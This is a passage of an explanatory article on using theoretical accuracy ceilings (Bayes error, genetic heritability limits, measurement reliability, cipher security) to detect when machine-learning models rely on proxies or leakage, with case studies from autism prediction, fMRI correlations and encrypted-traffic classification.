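# Detecting when an intended target is not learnable and a model must be using proxies

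## Unlearnable targets, proxies and accuracy ceilings

A machine-learning model that predicts a fact about a person or an image may use the evidence its designers intended, or something else in the data that correlates with the answer. Researchers cannot determine which from a test score alone. But they can sometimes work out the highest accuracy a model could reach using only the intended evidence. If a model exceeds that limit, and both the limit and the test are sound, it must be using other information.

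A perfect score is the clearest reason to suspect that a model is using a proxy. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) reported a model that distinguished autistic children from other children using photographs of the retina. They used 1,890 eyes from 958 participants, half of them autistic, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC on the test cases were all 1.00. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when only a tenth of each image was left.

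Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and a widely used checklist based on parents' reports catches about 83% of cases, so the source of the pictures matters. The autistic participants joined through a child psychiatry department between April and October 2022, while the comparison pictures came from the ophthalmology department's files for 2007 to 2023. The researchers cropped off the panels showing age, sex and examination date that most of the comparison pictures carried, but any remaining difference in camera settings or image processing could separate the groups as well as autism could. When the team tried to grade severity among the autistic participants, who had all been recruited the same way, the AUC fell to 0.74 on one scale and 0.44 on another.

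None of this is conclusive. Severity is a finer distinction, and the team had far fewer pictures for it. Both groups came from one hospital, which Kim and colleagues regard as a control on photographic variation, and earlier studies had found thinner nerve fibre layers in autistic people's retinas. But the paper has no experiment that could distinguish signs of autism from signs of which department took the picture.

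The target is the property that designers want the model to predict, here autism. The label represents the target in the data, here as a recorded diagnosis or the lack of one. The intended signal is the part of the input that should carry information about the target, here the anatomy of the retina. A proxy, which many papers call a shortcut, is a feature outside the intended signal that predicts the label in the data. The ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach from the intended signal alone.

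The ceiling rests on an older idea, the Bayes error: the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. For two classes, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, write it as

β = E[ min{ p(y = +1 | x), p(y = −1 | x) } ]

where x is the input, y the label and E the average over all inputs. If 70% of the cases with a certain x are positive, the best guess for that x is "positive", and it is wrong 30% of the time. Averaging that unavoidable share over every x gives β. The ceiling is one minus β, with the intended signal in the place of x.

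### Three ways for a target to be unlearnable

The input may hold no information about the target. A knee X-ray, for example, presumably contains almost none about whether the patient drinks beer. Predictability is a matter of degree. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places rolling dice at the unpredictable end of the scale, a mechanical clock at the other end, and complex systems in between. With no information, a model can do no better than always predict the more common class, which is right half the time if the classes are balanced. A weak signal might raise the accuracy ceiling to 55% or 60%.

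In other cases, the information is present but no feasible method can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, these have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The Bayes error allows for any function, so it can be low even when every practical model can only guess. The paper therefore counts only the information that a given family of models can use, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses the same measure to compare how hard datasets are. This kind of ceiling applies only to a stated family of methods and amount of computation, so a better method can raise it.

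The target may also have no well-defined value. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) argues this of criminality, since there is no principled way to say which photographs of a person, taken before and after a crime, show a criminal. A model may still predict the label very well, because the label has a definite value even when the target doesn't. The label may record only which database the photograph came from. The target itself has no accuracy ceiling to calculate, because there is no true value for a prediction to match.

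### The argument from excess accuracy

With a ceiling in hand the argument is short:

1. From the intended signal alone, no model can be right more than a share c of the time.
2. This model's measured accuracy exceeds c by more than sampling error.
3. So something other than the intended signal contributes to its answers.

Ceilings are more often used to decide whether further tuning is worthwhile. Xu and colleagues want them for this purpose, because tuning can gain little if the best algorithm is already near the limit. Ishida and colleagues mention a use more relevant here, which is that a model with an error rate below the Bayes error may have overfitted the test set.

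Premise 2 can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose the ceiling is 60% and the test set has 400 cases. A model exactly at the ceiling gets 240 right on average, but its score varies between test sets of that size with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. A score of 70% is 280 right, about four standard errors above the ceiling. A model at the ceiling would score that high by chance in roughly one test in 40,000. With only 40 cases, the standard error would be 7.7 points, and a score of 70% would be very weak evidence that the model had exceeded the ceiling.

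That calculation assumes that the cases are independent and the ceiling is known exactly, but real studies often meet neither condition. Two photographs of one person provide less information than photographs of two people. If the ceiling is an estimate with a standard error of 3 points, for example, the standard error of the gap grows to √(2.4² + 3²), or about 3.8 points. The 10-point excess is then 2.6 standard errors instead of four.

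The ceiling and the model's score must also measure the same thing. A ceiling on accuracy can't be compared directly with an AUC. Class balance matters too, because when 90% of cases belong to one class, a model can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting that class.

### Why the Bayes error of the whole input raises no alarm

Several methods can estimate a dataset's Bayes error, but checking whether a model's error is lower than that estimate can miss a proxy completely.

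In this example, half the images are labelled "yes" and half "no". The intended signal matches the label 60% of the time. The images also contain an artefact, such as a faint mark from one of two scanners, that matches the label 95% of the time. Among images with the same label, the signal and the artefact are independent. Each can indicate "yes" or "no", which gives four combinations.

| Artefact | Signal | Share of all cases | Chance that the label is "yes" | Share of all cases that the best guess gets wrong |
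|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 29.5% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| yes | no | 20.5% | 92.7% | 1.5% |
| no | yes | 20.5% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| no | no | 29.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In every row the best guess follows the artefact. The signal moves the confidence a little, from 93% to 97%, and never changes the decision. The errors add up to 5%, which is the Bayes error of the whole input and also exactly what the artefact would achieve alone. (The signal does leave a small mark on the ranking of cases: the best AUC goes from 0.95 with the artefact alone to 0.96 with both.)

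Suppose a model trained on these images has an error of 12%. The signal alone has an error floor of 40%, so the model's 88% accuracy is 28 points above the 60% ceiling for that signal. Only the comparison with the 40% floor reveals this. Compared with the Bayes error of 5%, the model's error looks unremarkable, and the model even seems to have room to improve.

The formula for Bayes error conditions on everything in x, so adding features to x can lower the error or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A dataset's Bayes error therefore reflects any predictive information its proxies add. Finding the accuracy ceiling for the intended signal alone requires either theory or data in which the artefact cannot help predict the target.

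### Other explanations for an excess

A model can score above the supposed ceiling because it uses a proxy. The main alternative explanations are leakage, selection of lucky results, a wrong estimate of the ceiling, and a real signal that nobody knew of.

Leakage means that information about the test answers has reached the model. In 2021, Wang and Avillach reported a network that diagnosed autism from common genetic variants with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.955, much better than other studies. Miller, Portlock and colleagues (2025), in *Code Error in "Diagnostic Classification and Prognostic Prediction Using Common Genetic Variants"*, found that the code indexed the training and test sets differently. In their simulations, an average of 80% of the test cases were also in the training data. With the error fixed, accuracy dropped to 60% and the AUC to 0.61. JMIR Publications confirmed the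 problems and retracted the 2021 paper (*Retraction*, 2025).

Researchers sometimes catch leakage in their own work with an informal version of the ceiling argument. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), on predicting which engineering students drop out, describes models that first scored a perfect 1.00 on every split of the data. Nobody had calculated a ceiling, but records of student life are far too noisy to allow perfect prediction. After the researchers removed the leaking variables, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell to about 0.94.

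*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, treats a feature that stands in for the outcome as a source of leakage. Separating proxies from leakage is useful in practice, though, because splitting the data properly removes any overlap between training and test cases but doesn't remove a proxy such as a scanner mark, which keeps predicting the outcome as long as new data come from the same source.

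A model can also rely on a proxy when the target is partly learnable. Spampinato and colleagues reported 82.9% accuracy at identifying, from brain waves, which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They showed all the pictures of each kind in a single block, so slow drifts in the recording distinguished the blocks, and every test trial came from a block that had also supplied many training trials. *Training on the test set?* (2018) found that accuracy fell to chance when training and test trials came from different blocks. It also found near-perfect accuracy when the labels marked only the block and had no connection with the objects on screen. However, *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) reached accuracy modestly above chance on new recordings in which the pictures appeared in random order, so the target was partly learnable.

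If a team tries many models and reports only the best, its score will look good partly by luck, even if the data has no flaws. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) shows that among K independent attempts with nothing to find, the largest test statistic in either direction is on average about √(2 ln 2K). For K = 100 this gives 3.3, though the terms the approximation leaves out bring it under 3. In the example with 400 test cases, the best of a hundred independent models whose true accuracy is 60% would score about 66%. The 70% score would still stand out, but a 66% score reported without mention of the other ninety-nine models would look like a clear excess when it was only the result of selection.

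The estimated ceiling may also be too low. An influential study of mobile-phone records by Song and colleagues put the upper limit on predicting a person's next location at 93%. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) found that recurrent neural networks, which keep a running memory of a sequence, exceeded limits estimated in this way. They attributed this to the estimation method, not to cheating by the networks. The method estimates how disorderly people's movements are from how well a compression algorithm shrinks the record, then converts that into a maximum accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues found that it largely missed dependencies between places visited far apart in time, so movements looked more random than they were and the limit came out too low. Another team had earlier estimated a limit of 88%, then reached 91% with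 a simple model that used only the previous location.

The alternative to proxy use that is hardest to rule out is a real signal that nobody knew about. The standard example comes from retinal photographs. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2017) predicted a patient's sex from these images with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference between the sexes, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they cannot tell them apart above chance. Anyone who used expert performance as the accuracy ceiling would have set it at 50% and concluded that the model was using a proxy.

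Models that predict a person's sex from retinal photographs are probably detecting real anatomical differences. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model to an AUC of 0.93 and tested it on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital that used a different camera. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%, mostly because of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision; in the other eyes it was 85.4%. A model that relied on a quirk of one camera would be unlikely to do so well with another. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, then looked for the differences themselves. They picked candidate features on 100 images, tested them on 400 others, and found that men have somewhat more branched vessel networks and a darker area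 around the optic disc.

These differences are small. The largest, 0.3 standard deviations, would by itself give an AUC of only about 0.58, so most of what the networks use remains unexplained. Still, what experts know is clearly a poor guide to how accurate a model can be, and the autism result could in principle be another discovery of the same kind. However, the autism model has not been tested on another hospital's photographs, a test the sex model passed.

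### Proxies below the ceiling

If a model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling and other explanations have been ruled out, the model must be using something besides the intended signal. But a model can also rely entirely on a proxy and score below the ceiling. Suppose the artefact in the earlier example with the 60% signal matched the label only 58% of the time. A model that followed the artefact and ignored the signal would score 58%, which is below the ceiling.

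Nothing special happens to a model when its accuracy passes the ceiling. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) trained small networks on data with a spurious feature and strengthened that feature's link to the label step by step. Accuracy rose as the link grew stronger, starting from the baseline where the feature was independent of the label. An accuracy ceiling would flag only the runs that scored above it. How many runs it flags depends on how accurately a model could predict the label from the intended signal alone. With a ceiling of 60%, a strong proxy can raise accuracy up to 40 points above it, compared with one point when the ceiling is 99%.

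## Ceilings derived from genetics, measurement error and encryption

Some accuracy ceilings come from theory and evidence outside the dataset. Family and population studies provide an upper limit on how well genes can predict a diagnosis, the reliability of two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, and the security of a cipher limits what anyone without the key can learn from encrypted data. Collecting cases badly may raise a model's score, but it doesn't change these limits.

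### The limit on genetic prediction

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, yet often only one of them has a given disease. Even a test that weighed every genetic variant perfectly would therefore make mistakes. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* (Wray, Yang and colleagues, 2010) derives the highest AUC such a test could reach from the disease's prevalence and heritability. Prevalence, K, is the share of people who get the disease. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in people's liability to the disease that comes from genetic differences.

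Liability here means the total of everything that raises or lowers a person's risk. Nobody can measure it directly, but in the model it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It is the sum of a genetic part with variance h² and an environmental part with variance 1 − h². People get the disease if their liability exceeds a threshold T, set so that a share K of the population lies above it.

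The AUC of a perfect genetic test is the probability that a random affected person has a higher genetic part than a random unaffected person. The derivation takes four steps:

1. If z is the height of the standard normal curve at T, the average liability is i = z/K among affected people and v = −iK/(1 − K) among unaffected people.
2. A share h² of each average is genetic, so the genetic parts average ih² and vh².
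3. Splitting the population at a threshold narrows the spread within each group. The variance of the genetic part is h²(1 − h²i(i − T)) among affected people and h²(1 − h²v(v − T)) among the rest.
4. If the genetic part is roughly normal in both groups, the difference between a random member of each is normal too. Its mean is (i − v)h² and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

The chance that this difference is positive is

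AUC_max = Φ( (i − v)h² / √( h²[(1 − h²i(i − T)) + (1 − h²v(v − T))] ) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal curve.

With a prevalence of 1%, T is 2.33, i is 2.67 and v is −0.03. If the heritability is 0.12, the groups' genetic averages differ by 2.69 × 0.12, or 0.32, and the genetic difference between random members of the two groups has a standard deviation of 0.48. The limit is Φ(0.68), or 0.75. If the heritability is 0.5, the same calculation gives Φ(1.55), or 0.94.

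Rare diseases have higher limits than common ones with the same heritability, because the affected people lie further out on the scale. A heritability of 0.2 allows an AUC of up to 0.81 at a prevalence of 1%, but only 0.71 at 50%. Wray and colleagues calculated limits of 0.79 for bladder cancer and 0.84 for depression, but 1.00, after rounding, for type 1 diabetes and Crohn's disease, so the limit hardly constrains prediction of those two.

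The formula also works in reverse. If Q is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a reported AUC, so that Φ(Q) equals the AUC, the classifier must account for this share of the variation in liability:

2Q² / ( (i − v)² + Q²[i(i − T) + v(v − T)] )

This is often the more useful direction, since it shows what a reported result would require.

### Which heritability to use for autism

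Estimates of autism's heritability vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. *Association of Genetic and Environmental Factors With Autism in a 5-Country Cohort* (Bai et al., 2019) reports a heritability of about 0.8. That figure covers all inherited influences, including rare variants, so a classifier that uses only common variants needs a ceiling based on those alone.

Even those estimates differ. *Identification of common genetic risk variants for autism spectrum disorder* (Grove et al., 2019) compared about 18,000 autistic people with 28,000 others and estimated that common variants explain 0.12 of the variation in liability. *Most genetic risk for autism resides with common variation* (Gaugler et al., 2014) estimated about 0.49 from Swedish data. The two studies used different statistical methods and groups diagnosed in different ways, and it isn't obvious which figure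 suits a new dataset.

The prevalence is uncertain too. Many genetic studies assume about 1%, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2025 that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds at its monitoring sites had an autism diagnosis. A higher prevalence lowers the limit slightly:

| Heritability | Maximum AUC at 1% prevalence | Maximum AUC at 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (common variants, low estimate) | 0.75 | 0.72 |
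| 0.5 (common variants, high estimate) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 (all inherited influences) | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In a sample with equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people, an AUC limit of 0.75 corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%, and a limit of 0.94 to about 87%.

### Two autism classifiers and the genetic limit

Wang and Avillach's classifier has an AUC of 0.955, which exceeds every common-variant limit in the table. To reach that AUC at a prevalence of 1%, the classifier would have to account for 57% of the variation in liability, nearly five times the estimate from Grove and colleagues. At a prevalence of 3%, it would have to account for 69%.

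The limit is also generous, because it assumes a test that includes every common variant and weights each one by its exact effect. Wang and Avillach's network used 100 variants and had to learn their effects from a collection of families with a single autistic child. If the comparison group consisted of relatives, the true limit was lower still, since an autistic person's relatives carry more of the same risk variants than strangers do.

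Anyone with the formula could have raised this objection in 2021, but according to Miller and colleagues, the field came to treat the classifier as the example to follow. The classifier paper states that nobody appeared in both the training and the test set, and it did not link to any code. Miller and colleagues found the overlap in one author's public repository, which contained a version of the code that matched the published results and figures.

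An overlap of about 80% of the test cases is enough to explain the whole result. If the network's accuracy was 60% on people it had never seen, as in the corrected runs, it needed an accuracy of about 95% on those it had already seen to reach 88% overall. Accuracy that high on previously seen cases is quite ordinary for a neural network.

The corrected AUC of 0.61, an average over 100 runs, corresponds to about 2% of the variation in liability, well within even the lowest limit. It may still be slightly too high, because Miller and colleagues kept the 100 variants from the original study. If Wang and Avillach chose those variants using everyone's data, the test cases had already influenced the model. Wang and Avillach did not reply to the letter, and JMIR Publications recorded that they neither agreed nor disagreed with the retraction.

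An older classifier got an excessive score in a different way. Skafidas and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder using gene pathway analysis*, built a test from 237 variants and reported that it was right for 85.6% of people of central European descent. It was right for 71.7% of a second sample, which combined autistic people from an American collection with controls from a British study of people born in 1958. Among Han Chinese people, its accuracy was only 56.4%.

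The first figure is about equal to the highest estimated limit for common variants, and it would mean that 237 variants captured nearly all of the combined influence of common variants. That is hard to believe, because thousands of variants each contribute a little to the condition. The 71.7% figure is more ambiguous, because it exceeds the 68% limit implied by the low heritability estimate but not the 87% limit implied by the high one.

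*Population structure confounds autism genetic classifier*, a reply by Belgard and colleagues (2014), attributes the result to differences in ancestry. Many variants that have nothing to do with autism are more common in some populations than in others, even within Europe. If the autistic people in a study have a different mix of ancestry from the controls, a classifier can separate the groups by ancestry. Ancestry is then a proxy present in the same genetic data as the intended signal.

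A second sample doesn't help if it has the same flaw, and American cases could easily differ in ancestry from British controls. The poor result among Han Chinese people fits this explanation but isn't decisive, because genuine genetic scores also lose accuracy in a different population.

No one could have determined from the genetic limit alone that Wang and Avillach's problem was leakage and that the earlier test's was probably ancestry. Properly splitting the training and test data fixes only the leakage.

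### The limit from unreliable measurements

A person who fills in the same anxiety questionnaire twice gets somewhat different scores. The questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from measurement error. In 1904, Charles Spearman worked out how such error weakens correlations.

Write each measurement as a true value plus an error: X = A + e and Y = B + f. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is therefore the covariance of A and B. But they do add to the variance of each measurement. With r_X as the reliability of X, the standard deviation of A is √r_X times that of X, and the same holds for B and Y. So

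corr(X, Y) = corr(A, B) × √(r_X × r_Y)

The correlation between the true values can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed √(r_X × r_Y), where r_X and r_Y are the reliabilities of the two measurements. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation can be at most about 0.75.

The same limit applies to a model. If its label is a questionnaire score with a reliability of 0.8, predictions based only on the true trait can't correlate with the label above √0.8, or about 0.89, even if the input reveals the trait perfectly. This matters for claims that models can predict personality from faces, where the labels are often questionnaire scores.

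*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) used the limit to challenge a whole body of research. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Prominent studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between activity in a brain region and a personality score. Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality measures at about 0.8 and that of fMRI measures at no more than about 0.7, so they thought correlations much above 0.75 should not occur.

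They then asked the researchers who wrote 55 articles how they had obtained the correlations they reported. More than half described a procedure with a selection error. These researchers calculated a correlation for each voxel, one of the thousands of small volumes into which an fMRI scan divides the brain. They then kept only the voxels whose correlations passed a threshold and reported the average correlation of those.

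With 16 participants, a correlation must be at least 0.74 in size to be significant at the 0.001 level. If a scan has 10,000 independent voxels and none is related to personality, about ten will reach that threshold by chance. The average size of the correlations in these voxels must exceed 0.74 because the researchers discarded everything lower, and a scatter plot of them looks convincing for the same reason. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the voxels with one set of data and measuring the correlation with another.

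Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) disagreed in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid way to find regions with a real effect, and that the survey had asked only how authors described and plotted their results afterwards. In their simulations, samples of the usual size rarely produced large correlations without a true effect. They accepted that selection inflates the reported size, but calculated from Vul and colleagues' collection of studies that the inflation was only about 0.12. They also disputed the assumptions behind the theoretical limit.

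These positions are closer than their titles make them seem, because a threshold strict enough to exclude false findings still exaggerates the true ones. A region may have a real link with personality even if the published correlation is much too high. The dispute over the limit is harder to settle, because the limit depends on reliabilities that few of the studies had measured. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the limit would rise from 0.75 to 0.9, and most of the suspicious correlations would no longer exceed it.

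Later work with much larger samples suggests that the correlations to expect are far below this limit. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) examined brain scans from about 50,000 people. The largest replicated correlation with a psychological measure was 0.16. The study mostly covered brain structure and connections between regions at rest, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to the activity that the earlier studies recorded. Still, a small study could have exaggerated a correlation of that size several times over and remained well below 0.75.

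### What a classifier can learn from encrypted traffic

Network operators want to know which website or application produced the traffic on their networks. Most web traffic now uses TLS, a protocol that encrypts the contents. Several teams have nevertheless trained neural networks to identify the source of individual packets, the small units in which data travels, with accuracies up to 98%. Some teams claimed that their models had found patterns in the encrypted contents.

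If a cipher is secure, a classifier that sees only the encrypted contents of two equally long messages can do practically no better than chance at telling which came from a bank and which from a newspaper. An eavesdropper could use a more accurate classifier to distinguish encrypted messages without the key, and a cipher counts as secure only if nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can do this. The current version of TLS, 1.3, also uses a different starting value for each message, so the same page looks different every time.

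Encryption doesn't hide how long the messages are, when they arrive or which direction they travel. A video service and a chat program differ in all of these, and the differences come from the applications themselves, so they can be part of the intended signal. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of packet lengths hardly changed, with a divergence of 0.06. The window size, a header field for how much data a computer can accept, had a divergence of 2.36.

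Packets also carry unencrypted headers, and some header fields identify a connection. When two computers connect, each picks a random starting point for its sequence number, which then increases with the amount of data sent. Packets from one connection therefore have similar sequence numbers. If a team splits packets randomly between training and test sets, a model can match a test packet to a training packet from the same connection and copy its label without learning anything about websites.

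*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this mattered for ET-BERT, a neural network that adapts a language model's design to packets, using traffic from 120 websites.

| Condition | Accuracy of ET-BERT |
|---|---|
| Packets divided at random, all fields left in | 97.4% |
| Same, but starting from random weights instead of the pretrained ones | 97.1% |
| Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomized in the test data | 19.5% |
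| Same fields removed from training and test data | 52.2% |
| All packets of a connection kept in either the training or the test set | 28.0% |

The fall to 19.5% shows how heavily the trained model relied on those fields, but not how well a model could do without them, because this one was trained with them available. Retrained without the fields, it reached 52.2%, though Zhao and colleagues think some leakage remained. Keeping each connection on one side of the split is a more realistic test, but that experiment's training sets were also composed differently, so the split may not explain the entire drop to 28.0%. Guessing among 120 equally common websites would be right less than 1% of the time, so the model was still using some real signal at 28.0%.

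Simpler models could exploit the same weakness. When packets were divided at random, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was right 98.9% of the time, mainly by using network addresses. Without the addresses, it used sequence and acknowledgement numbers and was still right 92.6% of the time.

These results show that the models used identifiers. They don't rule out that the contents helped as well. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested that directly in part of a series of 348 experiments. They trained ET-BERT and another network, YaTC, to distinguish ten websites at a time, so that chance was 10%. They trained each network afresh for every version of the input:

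| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 90% |
| Hardware addresses, network addresses and ports randomized | 51% | 62% |
| Encrypted contents only | 12% | 30% |
| Contents replaced by random bytes | 12% | 30% |
| Contents replaced by a single repeated value | 12% | 39% |

Random bytes were exactly as useful as the real encrypted contents, as the theory predicts. YaTC did better than chance because its input format preserves the length of each packet. Its accuracy improved when a constant value replaced the contents, probably because the lengths were then easier to detect. Cutting off half of the input reduced its accuracy from 39% to 31%. ET-BERT's format doesn't preserve lengths in a usable form, and its accuracy stayed near chance throughout.

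High accuracy on encrypted traffic can be legitimate if the model uses the right features. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a network called netFound identified 90.8% of whole connections correctly when no connection appeared in both the training and test data. It uses packet sizes and timing and omits network addresses. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) likewise finds that most of the useful information in strongly encrypted website traffic lies in the sequence of packets. LEXNet, one of the methods it compares, was 86% or 87% accurate with each of three ciphers. A model that depended on weaknesses in a particular cipher would probably vary more in accuracy between ciphers.

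More recent audits suggest that the size of the problem depends on the dataset. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used dataset of traffic with and without a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through an encrypted link. On average, 87% of an application's combinations of ports and protocol occurred with no other application. A small model given only the two port numbers and the sequence number was right 93.28% of the time, compared with 93.62% for a neural network given the first 600 bytes of each packet except the network addresses.

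The two models may use different information even though their scores match. When Cherepanov and colleagues hid the ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers from the neural network at test time, its accuracy dropped to 50.21%. When they retrained it without those fields, its accuracy recovered to 91.12%. The dataset evidently offers several ways to get a high score, and a model can learn another when one is removed.

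Wang and colleagues found the same redundancy when they statistically screened 19 public datasets for suspicious fields and removed fields from six. On 18 websites from the collection Zhao and colleagues used, erasing addresses and ports lowered one network's accuracy only from 98.9% to 97.3%. On ransomware traffic, the same change lowered the network's accuracy from 39.1% to 28.7%. Wang and colleagues had already removed the easiest use of sequence numbers by keeping each connection's packets together when they split the data. They also erased one group of fields at a time, so a small drop may mean only that another field carried the same information.

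### How each limit could be wrong

The genetic formula assumes that liability follows a normal distribution. That is reasonable if thousands of variants each have a small effect, but not if a few have large ones. Dreyfuss, Levner and colleagues (2012), in *How accurate can genetic predictions be?*, derived limits without that assumption. They searched all possible distributions of genetic risk that fit a given prevalence and heritability and took the one with the highest AUC. The limit was 0.89 for both type 2 diabetes and breast cancer.

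In the best case, some people have no genetic risk and everyone else's risk is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. For a condition with 1% prevalence, this raises the limit from 0.75 to about 0.80 if the heritability of liability is 0.12, and from 0.94 to about 0.97 if it is 0.5. Wang and Avillach's 0.955 is far above 0.80 but slightly below 0.97. So before anyone had seen the code, the case against their result depended on the lower heritability estimate or on the argument that 100 variants could not capture all the genetic risk.

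Heritability estimates for common variants usually add up the variants' separate effects, so they set a ceiling only for predictors that do the same. Because a neural network can also use interactions between variants, Dreyfuss and colleagues recommend broad-sense heritability, which includes interactions, as the ceiling for predictors in general.

The limit can also be too high. Relatives share homes and habits as well as genes, and a study that attributes all of their similarity to genes overestimates heritability. A proxy can then raise a score further without exceeding the limit. New mutations, which a child doesn't inherit, have the reverse effect and make the limit too low. As Wray and colleagues point out, they don't make relatives more alike, so a test that includes them could legitimately exceed a limit derived from siblings.

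The formula gives the limit for distinguishing randomly chosen affected people from randomly chosen unaffected people. If a study recruits only severe cases and excludes controls with any trace of the condition, the groups differ more than random samples would, and a classifier can exceed the limit without using proxies.

The limit on correlations depends mainly on the assumption that the errors in the two measurements are independent. If they aren't, the observed correlation has a second term, equal to the correlation between the errors multiplied by √((1 − r_X)(1 − r_Y)). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, that term can be as large as 0.24, which raises the maximum correlation from 0.75 to 0.99. Shared errors are common. For example, a person in a bad mood may score higher on an anxiety questionnaire and look tense in a photograph taken the same day. A model that exceeds the limit by detecting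 the mood is using a proxy if the target is a lasting trait, but not if the target is how the person felt that day.

The kind of reliability also has to match the claim. The same questionnaire can have different limits, because agreement between questions in one sitting includes the effects of mood, while agreement between sittings a month apart mostly excludes them. The limit applies to the correlation in the population, and a sample can exceed it. In a sample of 16 people, a true correlation of 0.75 will often appear as 0.8 or more. Chance could therefore explain one small study above the limit, but it is hard to attribute dozens of them to chance, as in the literature that Vul and colleagues reviewed.

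The theory that encrypted traffic contents have no learnable patterns is unlikely to be wrong, but people are much more likely to misapply it to data that isn't encrypted. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked the most popular datasets and found that 98.9% of sessions in the VPN collection were unencrypted, as were 89.3% of those in a collection of traffic from Tor, a network designed for anonymity. Some of the encrypted sessions used old ciphers with known weaknesses. A model that finds patterns in packet contents from these datasets may therefore be using data that was unencrypted or weakly encrypted.

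Even encrypted connections begin with a partly readable exchange called the handshake, in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt. The handshake often includes the name of the website. Researchers often use that name to label their data, so a model that can see it can get the label directly from it. Other parts of the handshake are less obvious clues. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the collection of 120 websites, from which the collection's creators had removed the message that contains the name. The study hid addresses and ports, used the first five remaining packets of each connection, and put no connection in both the training and test data.

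The network was right 90.35% of the time. Shuffling the contents of every packet but the first lowered accuracy only to 89.04%. Shuffling only the first packet's contents lowered it to 61.14%, about the same as replacing all the contents with random values. The first packet often contains the server's half of the handshake, which is readable. Anyone who assumed that all the contents were encrypted would have expected them to add nothing to accuracy, and would have treated the roughly 30 points they added as proof of leakage. Whether the server's handshake counts as intended signal or as a proxy depends on the purpose of the classifier, since a website can change its server software without changing anything a visitor sees.

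Liu and colleagues also tested traffic from Tor, which hides the website's own handshake under further layers of encryption. Scored on individual packets, their best network reached an average F1 score of only 26% across the applications.

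## Estimating irreducible error from data and labels

Most targets have no heritability estimate or cipher from which to derive a ceiling, so researchers estimate the Bayes error (the irreducible error) from the dataset itself. Some methods use the inputs and their labels to measure how much the classes overlap. Others use only the labels and measure how often people disagree about them.

Overestimating irreducible error sets the performance ceiling too low, so a model that uses only the intended signal can seem to exceed it. Underestimating the error sets the ceiling too high, so a model can use a proxy without exceeding it.

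### Copying the nearest case

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts that a case has the same label as the most similar other case. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data, this classifier's error rate sets an upper and a lower limit on the Bayes error.

Suppose there are two classes, and a share η of the cases with input x are positive. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour has practically the same input, so its label is a second random draw with the same η. Copying it fails when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). If e is the smaller of η and 1 − η, the best possible guess at x is wrong with probability e, and copying is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e). Two facts then give the limits:

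1. Because e is at most 1/2, 2(1 − e) is at least 1, and copying is wrong at least as often as the best guess. Averaged over all inputs, the nearest-neighbour error R is therefore at least the Bayes error β.
2. The average of e² is at least the square of the average of e. So R, which equals 2β minus twice the average of e², is at most 2β(1 − β).

Solving the second inequality for β gives

(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 ≤ β ≤ R

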